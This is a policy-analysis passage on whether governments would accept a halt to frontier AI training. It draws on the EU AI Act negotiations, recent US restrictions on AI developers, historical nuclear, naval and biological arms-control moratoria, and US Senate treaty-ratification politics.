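In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, although the rules were far milder than a halt. The European Parliament wanted them in the AI Act, the main law on artificial intelligence that the European Union was then completing. The three governments proposed codes of conduct instead. In a joint paper, they suggested that developers publish basic information about their models and face no penalties at first.

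France and Germany each had a promising company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, was building models to compete with OpenAI's. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its co-founding advisers. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million in funding that November from a group that included SAP and Bosch. Both companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Italy had no developer of similar standing, so protecting a national champion is a weaker explanation for its position.

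The proposed duties would also have bound American companies that sold models in Europe. Equal rules did not satisfy governments whose companies were small and behind, since complying can burden a small developer more than a large one. A common trigger rule has the opposite effect because it stops the leader first. France might accept such a rule more readily than it did the AI Act's duties, at least while Mistral remained well below the trigger.

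The three governments gave way in December. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and summarize their training data, with exemptions for many open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the time, GPT-4 was probably above that threshold and Mistral's released models were below it, so the heaviest duties would at first fall mainly on American companies.

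All EU governments, including France, Germany and Italy, endorsed the text of the AI Act in February 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Italy passed its own AI law that September but added no duties beyond those in the Act. In November 2025 France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not to its duties on general-purpose models.

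The Act gives no authority an express power to stop a training run, but it lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. France has therefore accepted that an outside body can take the product of its national champion, Mistral, off the market. But France had already accepted the EU's laws and courts, and the rule also applies to Mistral's foreign competitors in Europe. France would have to give up considerably more to accept an international body that could halt Mistral's training while those competitors continued.

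### The restrictions compared

The voluntary pauses are included for comparison, although no government ordered them.

| Measure | Who had to comply | Who did not | Duration | Did training stop? | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | All other developers | 18 days in June 2026 | No | US Commerce Department |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | All other developers | About two weeks | No | US government, informally; OpenAI could have refused |
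| Review under the June executive order | Developers of closed frontier models, if they volunteer | Developers of open-weight models, including Chinese ones | Up to 30 days per model | No | US president |
| Voluntary training pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, by their own choice | All other developers | Weeks | In part | Each company |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Companies offering models to the public in China | Developers that do not serve the Chinese public | Since 2023; some approvals took months | No | Chinese government |
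| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers that supply models in the EU | Developers that stay out of the EU market | Since August 2025 | No | EU lawmakers |

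## Past arms limits that left some rivals free

No government restriction on AI has yet stopped a leading developer from training its next model. But governments have several times stopped testing or building a weapon while a rival remained free to continue. These decisions show what made such restraint acceptable to the people responsible for a country's security, and what led them to abandon it.

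The closest parallel to a training halt is a ban on nuclear testing. Countries explode new bomb designs to find out whether they work. A country that stops testing can keep its bombs and build more of the same kind, but it cannot be confident in a new design. Similarly, a halted AI company could keep selling its current models but could not train successors.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear weapons, and radioactive fallout from the tests had caused protests around the world. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and within days all three countries had stopped testing. The halt did not include France, which was preparing its first test.

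A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to lead the Soviet Union "in nearly all weight classes" of nuclear warhead by the end of 1958, according to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. The group expected that lead to shrink if testing continued, because both countries were approaching practical limits and the Soviet Union had more room to improve. The scientists could not agree on whether a test ban would help or harm the United States militarily. They also warned that the American weapons laboratories would decline during a halt, and that the speed of the decline would depend partly on whether staff thought the halt was permanent.

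The military firmly opposed a test ban. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles accepted that the Soviet Union would catch up more slowly without tests, but he broadly agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that a ban would work to the "distinct disadvantage" of the United States. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*, he explained that it would interrupt work on missile defense and lighter warheads, while the Soviet Union could make up for weaker warheads with larger missiles. He would accept a ban only as part of a wider agreement on weapons stockpiles, armed forces and surprise attack. The Joint Chiefs' chairman, General Nathan Twining, expected any suspension to become permanent. In *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, he argued that world opinion would prevent the United States from resuming tests even if it believed the Soviet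 Union was cheating.

Eisenhower stopped nuclear testing anyway, partly to improve his country's reputation. He had complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

France exploded its first nuclear bomb on 13 February 1960, but the other three countries did not test for another 18 months. When the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, it cited the French tests and rising international tension, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The French program looks more like a justification for resuming than the main cause. Moscow could claim that the tests helped the other side because France was an American ally, but France was far behind, and Burr and Montford point to pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from his own military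 during a crisis over Berlin.

In July 1961 a panel of American scientists saw no urgent need to resume nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, they expected the United States to keep its technological lead for some time if both sides refrained from testing, but thought the Soviet Union could overtake it through three or four years of extensive secret tests. They did not know whether any secret tests had already occurred. The Soviet Union later broke the moratorium openly and carried out about 50 tests within months. Time reported that a new panel under Bethe then found the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some.

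Twining was wrong about this moratorium, because the United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union broke it. But President Kennedy waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. Under a common trigger rule for AI, a state would face a similar risk if its rival prepared to restart while its own halted company lost staff and momentum.

### The partial ban of 1963

The three countries failed to agree on a complete ban, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. The United States at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind in AI might resist inspection for the same reason, even if it intended to comply.

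In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. France and China did not join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three countries still kept to the ban, because they could test underground. A 1961 panel had already concluded that a restriction to underground tests would not seriously limit the range of weapons the United States could develop.

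The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground testing became routine. A government might likewise be more willing to accept an AI halt that exempted smaller training runs or work on algorithms, but those exemptions could allow much of the dangerous progress to continue.

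### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing without waiting for the United States. His moratorium began on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was due to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The United States, Britain and France kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt in January 1986 and again in March. His government declared it over in April, after two more American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. He renewed it after the Chernobyl accident later that month.

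The Reagan administration called Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests "a propaganda ploy", the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* reported. The administration argued that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, to make sure they were safe and worked. White House spokesman Larry Speakes also said the Soviet Union had been gaining on the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*.

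Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* presents a background paper that Soviet officials wrote in 1986 for Gorbachev's meeting with Reagan in Iceland. They concluded that stopping nuclear tests alone would lead to American superiority, especially in new weapons, while a joint ban would preserve parity. They judged the two countries' long-range nuclear forces to be about equal in technical quality. They were more worried about new weapons such as X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, which both countries hoped could destroy missiles in flight. By their count, the United States had carried out ten tests for such lasers and the Soviet Union five, with three more postponed because of the moratorium on testing.

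The paper also suggested how Moscow could catch up if Washington refused again. It could propose a joint ban that would begin one or two years later, and test faster in the meantime. A government that had halted its own AI company first might ask for a similar delay before a worldwide halt. Its rival would then face a faster race just before the halt.

The moratorium caused friction with the Soviet military, according to reporting in the CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987). In a televised speech in August 1986, Gorbachev also acknowledged letters from ordinary citizens alarmed by continued American testing, according to an American analysis in the Reagan Library. He had an economic reason to persist, since he believed the arms race was already straining the Soviet Union to its limits.

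By December his officials thought the moratorium had become too risky. In a memo to the Communist Party's Central Committee, published by the Wilson Center (1986), they called it politically valuable but warned that continuing it after 23 American tests might harm Soviet security. The government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, which took place on 3 February. The Soviet Union tested on 26 February, nearly 19 months after it had stopped, and had conducted 16 tests by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

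That same week, the two governments agreed to begin full-scale negotiations on testing. The moratorium may have contributed to this, but it did not persuade the United States to stop testing. Gorbachev's repeated deadlines gave Reagan little reason to act, because Gorbachev extended the moratorium each time without getting what he had asked for. If Washington halted an American AI company in the hope that Beijing would follow, it would need to decide how long to wait.

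### The American moratorium from 1992

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month suspension, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law in October. Russia and France had already stopped testing, but China had not. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium on condition that no other country tested, and told the Energy Department to be ready to resume testing.

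China tested a nuclear weapon on 5 October 1993. Clinton could have resumed American testing, but in March 1994 he extended the US moratorium again. China carried out six more tests by July 1996, and France broke its own moratorium with six tests in 1995 and 1996. All the main nuclear powers then signed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion. The treaty has never entered into force, but the American moratorium continued.

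The United States' lead made this restraint relatively safe. By September 1996 it had carried out 1,032 nuclear explosions and China 45, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. A few more Chinese tests could improve China's weapons without threatening American superiority. The American weapons laboratories had wanted more tests to check the safety and reliability of their bombs, but got a large program of computer simulation and laboratory experiments instead. The end of the Cold War also made new bomb designs less urgent.

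Twining's prediction was more accurate this time, since a nine-month suspension lasted more than three decades. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Security officials asked to approve a six-month AI halt could cite the 1992 suspension as evidence that a temporary halt may be hard to end. Supporters of the AI halt could reply that the suspension lasted because successive presidents saw little need to end it.

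### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large battleships. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total weight of these ships in each navy. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Germany and the Soviet Union were not part of the agreement, though neither then had a navy that could threaten the leading powers.

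The United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone else, but it offered to scrap 30 large warships, half of them still under construction. Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, insisted that Japan needed 70% of the American limit. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for less. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer close to home.

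The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, so the navies began competing to build them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too. It allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equal tonnage in submarines, but a smaller share in heavy cruisers. Katō Kanji, who by then headed the naval general staff, opposed the treaty and resigned after the government signed it. In November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the next year.

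France and Italy stayed out of the London treaty's main limits, so the treaty allowed a member to exceed its limits if ships built by a country outside them threatened that member's security. The system ended because Japan, one of the countries bound by the limits, withdrew, not because of rivals outside them. Japan's navy had come to see the unequal ratios as both a danger and an insult. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

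The battleship limits had lasted nearly 15 years, and Finke considers the Washington treaty relatively successful. But Japan's exit illustrates a weakness of a worldwide AI halt that keeps China seven months behind the United States. Chinese leaders might accept such a halt at first, as Katō Tomosaburō accepted the naval limits, and later face officials who found permanent second place intolerable. An agreement that let China catch up would avoid that resentment, but it would require a bigger concession from Washington.

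### The missile treaty of 1987

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned their countries from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not bind China, Britain, France or any other country.

Gorbachev had been willing to start disarming before Britain, France and China did. Under the plan he announced in January 1986, those three countries would begin only from 1990, by freezing their arsenals, according to the National Security Archive. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and covered only ground-launched missiles. China had relatively few missiles of that kind, and the Soviet Union kept many other weapons that could reach China.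 The United States could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, while some Soviet officers resented how much their side had to destroy.

China built up its land-based missiles over the next three decades, and by 2017 the American commander in the Pacific estimated that the treaty would have banned about 95% of them if China had signed it. Russian President Vladimir Putin had already complained in 2007 that many other countries had missiles the treaty barred Russia from having.

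In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States stayed in the treaty for another five years. When the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, it gave the Russian violation, which its NATO allies had confirmed, as the formal reason. China had never joined the treaty, and its missiles were a separate strategic reason for leaving. Trump mentioned China when he announced his plan to withdraw, and the day after the withdrawal Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia.

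It is hard to tell whether Russia's violation or China's missiles alone would have led the United States to leave the INF Treaty. Washington stayed in despite China's missiles during the long period when it believed Russia was complying, and Obama stayed in despite the Russian violation. An AI halt that bound only the United States and China could face the same pressures if one of them cheated while a third country caught up. But the INF Treaty lasted more than 30 years before the United States left, and a lead in AI could disappear in months.

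### Biological weapons and the hydrogen bomb

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and limited American work to defensive research such as vaccines. The Joint Chiefs preferred to keep some ability to make the weapons, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favored ending the program. Germs act slowly and can spread unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also feared that an American program would help poorer countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

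The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992. The United States never restarted its own offensive program, even after it learned of the Soviet one. According to Finke, no country has used the convention's withdrawal clause, although the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations.

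Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American program continued in secret after Nixon's decision to end it. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. A government that halted an AI company and hoped for a Chinese response would therefore need to let outsiders confirm the halt.

President Truman had faced a similar choice over the hydrogen bomb and decided the other way. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. Some scientists wanted to respond with a crash program to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. In October an advisory committee chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against the program. Most members wanted the United States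 never to build the bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought it could detect a violation because any country building the bomb would have to test it.

The committee's majority argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe a debate over military strategy, the balance of power and scientists' role in deciding how to use nuclear weapons. Truman settled it in a meeting of a few minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said they could, decided that the United States had to go ahead.

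The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, since in 1952 it also tested an atomic bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb had begun before Truman decided to pursue one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, believed that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Truman may have overestimated the urgency, but he was probably right that the Soviet Union would not have stopped.

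### Why some restraints lasted

The table leaves out the hydrogen bomb, because Truman rejected restraint.

| Restraint | Who stopped | Who remained free | Position of those who stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits, 1922 | Five naval powers, at unequal levels | Germany and the Soviet Union | United States able to outbuild all others | Nearly 15 years; Japan withdrew |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | France | United States ahead of the Soviet Union, both far ahead of France | 34 months; Soviet Union resumed |
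| Ban on tests above ground, 1963 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | France, China | Underground tests still allowed | Still in force |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Soviet Union | All other nuclear powers | Level with the United States overall, behind in new weapons | Nearly 19 months; Soviet Union resumed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | China and all others | Missiles on ships and aircraft still allowed | 31 years; United States withdrew |
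| American test moratorium, 1992 | United States | China | Far ahead of China | More than 30 years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, later in secret | Protected by nuclear weapons | More than 50 years |

A large lead helped the United States tolerate China's tests after 1992, but a lead was not enough to preserve the earlier moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961 while the United States was still ahead and willing to wait. Japan and the Soviet Union both abandoned limits when they believed they were behind or falling behind. China might therefore be more likely than the United States to abandon a common trigger rule for AI, particularly in month 7 of the worked example, when China's own developer would have to stop for the first time.

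Arms limits were easier to sustain when a rival joined later, as China did when it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, but some lasted without this. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests survived 16 years of Chinese testing in the atmosphere, and the American renunciation of biological weapons survived a secret Soviet program. In both cases the armed forces had another way to do the same job. They could test nuclear weapons underground, and because they already had those weapons, they had little need for biological ones. They also had alternatives under the INF Treaty, and under the 1992 US moratorium on nuclear testing once simulation had replaced explosions.

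The hydrogen bomb shows that a substitute has to satisfy the officials who would depend on it. Oppenheimer's committee thought atomic bombs were good enough, but the Joint Chiefs and Truman did not. Under a developer-only halt, Washington could still turn to models from the halted company's American competitors, which would be a fairly convincing substitute. A national halt would remove that option, as the Soviet moratorium did for Gorbachev's weapons designers.

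These comparisons rest on a handful of famous cases, and several possible causes often changed together. In 1992, for example, the United States had a large lead, a new simulation program and no Soviet enemy, so nobody can say how long the moratorium would have lasted under only one of those conditions. Historians also know most about decisions that reached a president or a treaty conference. Weapons programs that governments quietly dropped, or kept with little debate, might show a different pattern.

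Most of the cases also concern weapons that belonged to governments. Stopping could save those governments money, which partly explains why it appealed to Gorbachev and to Japan in 1922, whereas an AI halt would cost a private company sales and its investors part of their stake. War on the Rocks adds that cheating is harder to detect because AI has both civilian and military uses, and that great powers are reluctant to limit a technology whose future military value is uncertain. Truman faced similar uncertainty in 1950, when he had to decide whether to pursue a hydrogen bomb that did not yet exist, so his decision may be a better guide to a training halt than treaties on finished ships and missiles. But he was deciding for the whole country, and a halt that bound only the leading developers would let other American companies keep working.

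## Ratification votes and the conditions attached to them

Truman took only a few minutes to decide to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and he did so without a vote in Congress. But a president would need the Senate's consent for a treaty that halted training at an American AI company. Senators have voted several times on agreements that left a rival unrestricted or gave it better terms, and they have tolerated some kinds of inequality more than others.

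### Agreements that can pass at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain both with foreign governments and with the people at home who could block the result. A country's win-set is all the agreements that would pass its domestic approval process. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Each term of an AI treaty, such as the length of a halt or the companies it covers, would gain some supporters at home and lose others.

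Putnam counts any domestic decision needed to carry out an agreement as approval, even if no legislature is involved. He mentions the special role of Japan's military in approving the 1930 naval treaty. An AI company could similarly make a halt unworkable by withholding its test results, even after every legislator had voted for the halt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington and Beijing are negotiating how long each halt under a common trigger rule should last. Beijing wants time to catch up and will accept nothing shorter than four months. A simple majority of senators would accept up to eight months, but two-thirds would accept only up to five. If a simple majority were enough, the governments could choose any length from four to eight months. The two-thirds rule would limit them to between four and five months, which suits Washington. If the longest halt that two-thirds of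 senators would accept were three months, no agreement would be possible.

A small win-set helps a negotiator until it rules out every possible deal. During talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, American officials repeatedly warned Panama that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But a small win-set also makes a government less reliable, because it may have to break a promise that it cannot get approved at home. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection." Beijing would have to consider this risk before offering anything in return for an American president's signature.

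Legislators compare a treaty with having no treaty, not with their ideal treaty. Putnam expects the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified, to shrink when people think they would lose little without an agreement. A senator who shared Trump's view that people exaggerate the dangers of AI could reject even very favorable terms. A serious accident might win more votes for a halt than any change to its wording.

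### Two-thirds of the Senate

The US Senate approves a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. If all 100 attend, supporters need 67 votes, so 34 senators can block the treaty. A party with 51 seats would need 16 votes from outside the party even if all its own members agreed. Putnam quotes former president Jimmy Carter, who called the two-thirds rule an "unhappy and unique feature of our democracy" and complained that it keeps presidents from submitting many treaties.

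The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties can defeat an AI halt even when most senators want one. Suppose, to adapt an example of Putnam's, that 45 senators would accept a halt on one company but would rather have no agreement than stop every American developer. Another 45 would accept a national halt but see no point in stopping one company while its competitors continue. The remaining ten would accept either. Each kind of halt would then beat no agreement by 55 votes to 45, well short of the 67 needed.

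It may also matter who is president. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines the old idea that only a hawk can make peace with an enemy, as the anti-communist Richard Nixon did when he went to China. It argues that presidents with a softer reputation can overcome their disadvantage by making deals with other political leaders. Trump, who has insisted on staying ahead of China, would probably have to offer Republican senators less for their votes than a president who had long favored a pause.

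### Unequal limits in 1972

In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear arms agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set equal limits on missile defenses. The five-year Interim Agreement essentially froze each country's missile launchers at existing levels. The Soviet Union had more launchers, 2,130 to the United States' 1,710, according to an editorial in the Congressional Record (1972).

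The Nixon administration argued that the United States made up for this with more advanced multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and better technology. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, was unconvinced and said, "You cannot freeze technology," meaning that the American advantages might disappear while the limits remained. His amendment urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

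The U.S. Congress (1972) approved the unequal agreement in a resolution that also endorsed a US–Soviet declaration on "the principle of equality". Jackson did not stop the agreement, but his amendment affected the next round of talks. In 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings for long-range missiles and bombers, and the treaty they signed in 1979 also set equal totals. The Senate never voted on that treaty, because Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

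Senators could accept the Interim Agreement partly because it was temporary. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" that gave negotiators time to work on a fuller treaty. The same argument might help an AI halt of a few months. But the five-year freeze required little of the United States, which had no plans to build more launchers in that period. An American company that crossed a capability trigger, by contrast, would almost certainly have plans for its next model.

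Jackson's standard would not rule out a common trigger rule, but his remark about technology is harder to reconcile with one. If Chinese developers found better training methods during the halts, they could pull ahead when the halts ended, even though both countries had obeyed the same limits.

### Byrd–Hagel and the demand for shared duties

The vote that counts most heavily against one-sided duties was about climate change. In 1997 governments were preparing to negotiate an agreement in Kyoto that would require rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions but set no new limits for developing countries, including China. Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote a resolution against such a deal. ProPublica's *S.RES.98* lists 64 cosponsors from both parties. The US Senate passed the resolution 95–0 on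 25 July.

The US Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution declared that the United States should not sign an agreement that bound rich countries unless developing countries also accepted specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, and the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Putnam had written a decade earlier that the expectation of defeat can end an agreement without a formal vote.

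The unanimous vote makes opposition to a climate agreement look broader than it was. Senators who wanted strong action on emissions could also support the resolution, because it called for more countries to take part without demanding that China make the same cuts as the United States.

An AI rule that named American companies and exempted Chinese ones would fail the Byrd–Hagel test. A rule with a common trigger might pass, since China would accept a binding commitment on the same day as the United States. A strict senator could still object that the commitment had no schedule. In the worked example, the leading Chinese developer does not have to stop until month 7, and if its progress slowed, it might not have to stop for years. A halt on one company would pass the test of economic harm more easily than a national halt, because customers could turn to the company's American competitors.

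### The demand that Russia ratify first

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and allows inspectors to check that they comply. When the US Senate took it up in April 1997, Russia had signed but not ratified it, and several governments that the United States suspected of having such weapons had not joined.

Senators had agreed on 28 conditions for American membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention but disagreed about five more, which the Congressional Record (1997) sets out. One would have kept the United States out until the president certified that Russia had ratified the convention, complied with earlier agreements and stopped all chemical weapons activity. Another would have made the United States wait for China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran and Iraq to join, along with other state sponsors of terrorism.

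Opponents of the convention complained that it was not global. Four former defense secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, supported them, according to the Congressional Record. At least one senator warned that he might withdraw his support if his colleagues removed the disputed conditions.

Supporters replied that waiting for Russia would let hardliners in its parliament decide American policy. Retired general Edward Rowny told senators that an American refusal would give the Russians an excuse "on a silver platter". Another argument in the Congressional Record was that Russia would lose too much by staying out of the convention's governing organization while the United States was in it. American chemical companies would also face trade restrictions if the United States stayed out. Above all, the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons and no longer planned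 to use them, whatever other countries did.

The Senate struck out all five disputed conditions and approved the convention 74–26 on 24 April. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. The convention entered into force five days later, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) records.

Russia ratified that November. This fits the supporters' prediction, although the Russian parliament had begun to debate the convention before the American vote. North Korea has never joined, so the condition that named it would still be keeping the United States out. But membership did not guarantee compliance. Senators already knew of reports that Russia had developed new chemical agents, and in 2018 Britain accused Russia of using one, Novichok, in an attempted murder in Salisbury.

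The vote shows that senators will accept a common rule while important rivals are still outside it, at least for a weapon the armed forces no longer want. They would be less willing to do so for AI. A demand that China stop first would make little sense under a common trigger rule, because China's developer would not yet have reached the trigger. Before any American company stopped, senators could instead require the president to certify that China had ratified the treaty, passed a law to enforce it and admitted inspectors.

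### Conditions that leave a treaty intact

Putnam points out that a legislature cannot amend an agreement without reopening the negotiations. The Senate can therefore attach demands on its own government much more easily than on other countries. One of the five conditions the Senate struck out would have required the convention's members to delete an article, and any member could have vetoed that change.

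The conditions that remained mostly placed requirements on the president. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, he had to send an American representative to every conference on amendments and submit any amendment to the Senate. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that Clinton accepted the conditions but noted that they could not change the constitutional division of powers.

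Another surviving condition concerned the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their controls on chemical exports. The Senate declared that the group's collapse, or a substantial weakening of its controls, would be a fundamental change in circumstances, which would give the United States an argument for leaving the convention. Senators voting on an AI halt could treat the controls on chip sales to China the same way without amending the treaty. But China wants the United States to lift those controls and might refuse to ratify because of such a condition.

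### Equal terms that failed in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the 1996 ban on all nuclear explosions, bound every member equally. Its entry-into-force clause kept it from binding anyone until 44 named countries had joined, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It could not have bound the United States while any of the 44 stayed out.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Only four Republicans supported it, and Senator Byrd voted "present", according to Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Dannheisser's *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (1999) called it the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement negotiated by a president's administration.

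Senators at the hearings mainly questioned whether the United States could detect cheating and whether it could keep its own weapons safe and reliable without exploding any, the Arms Control Association reported. *The Washington Post* had just reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, according to AIP, a physics organization. The simulation program meant to replace testing was only a few years old.

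Party politics also hurt the treaty. Leading senators from both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, and some Republicans who opposed the treaty as written wanted the delay. The attempt failed on the day of the vote. Fewer senators therefore wanted to reject the treaty for good than voted against it.

A worldwide AI halt would raise the same two doubts. Senators would ask whether inspectors could find a hidden training run, and whether the United States could defend itself for months or years with the models it already had. Requiring China to join first would resolve neither doubt. A long list of required countries would also give each one a veto. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, partly because it requires ratification by the United States, which has not ratified it. An AI treaty that required only the United States and China to join would enter into force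 more easily, but other countries could then attract the companies it stopped.

### The four safeguards of 1963

The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty 80–19 on 24 September 1963, with 14 votes more than it needed, even though France and China stayed out. American military leaders had doubts about the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support it on condition that the government adopt four safeguards: an extensive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting violations. Before the vote, President Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on these points.

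Each safeguard has a possible equivalent for an AI halt.

| Safeguard in 1963 | Equivalent for an AI halt | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue underground tests | Allow small training runs and defensive cyber research | Small runs could produce methods for the next dangerous model |
| Maintain the laboratories | Pay the halted company to keep its researchers and chips | Taxpayers would support a company that had built a dangerous model |
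| Stay ready for atmospheric tests | Keep the unfinished model and a plan to restart training | Thieves could steal the model, and rivals might expect an early restart |
| Improve detection | Track advanced chips and large data centers in China | China would ask for the same access in the United States |

Underground testing was the most valuable safeguard in 1963. Clinton also offered safeguards in 1999, including being ready to leave the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty if the government could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. His safeguards persuaded fewer senators, partly because the treaty would have barred the laboratories from conducting any nuclear explosions.

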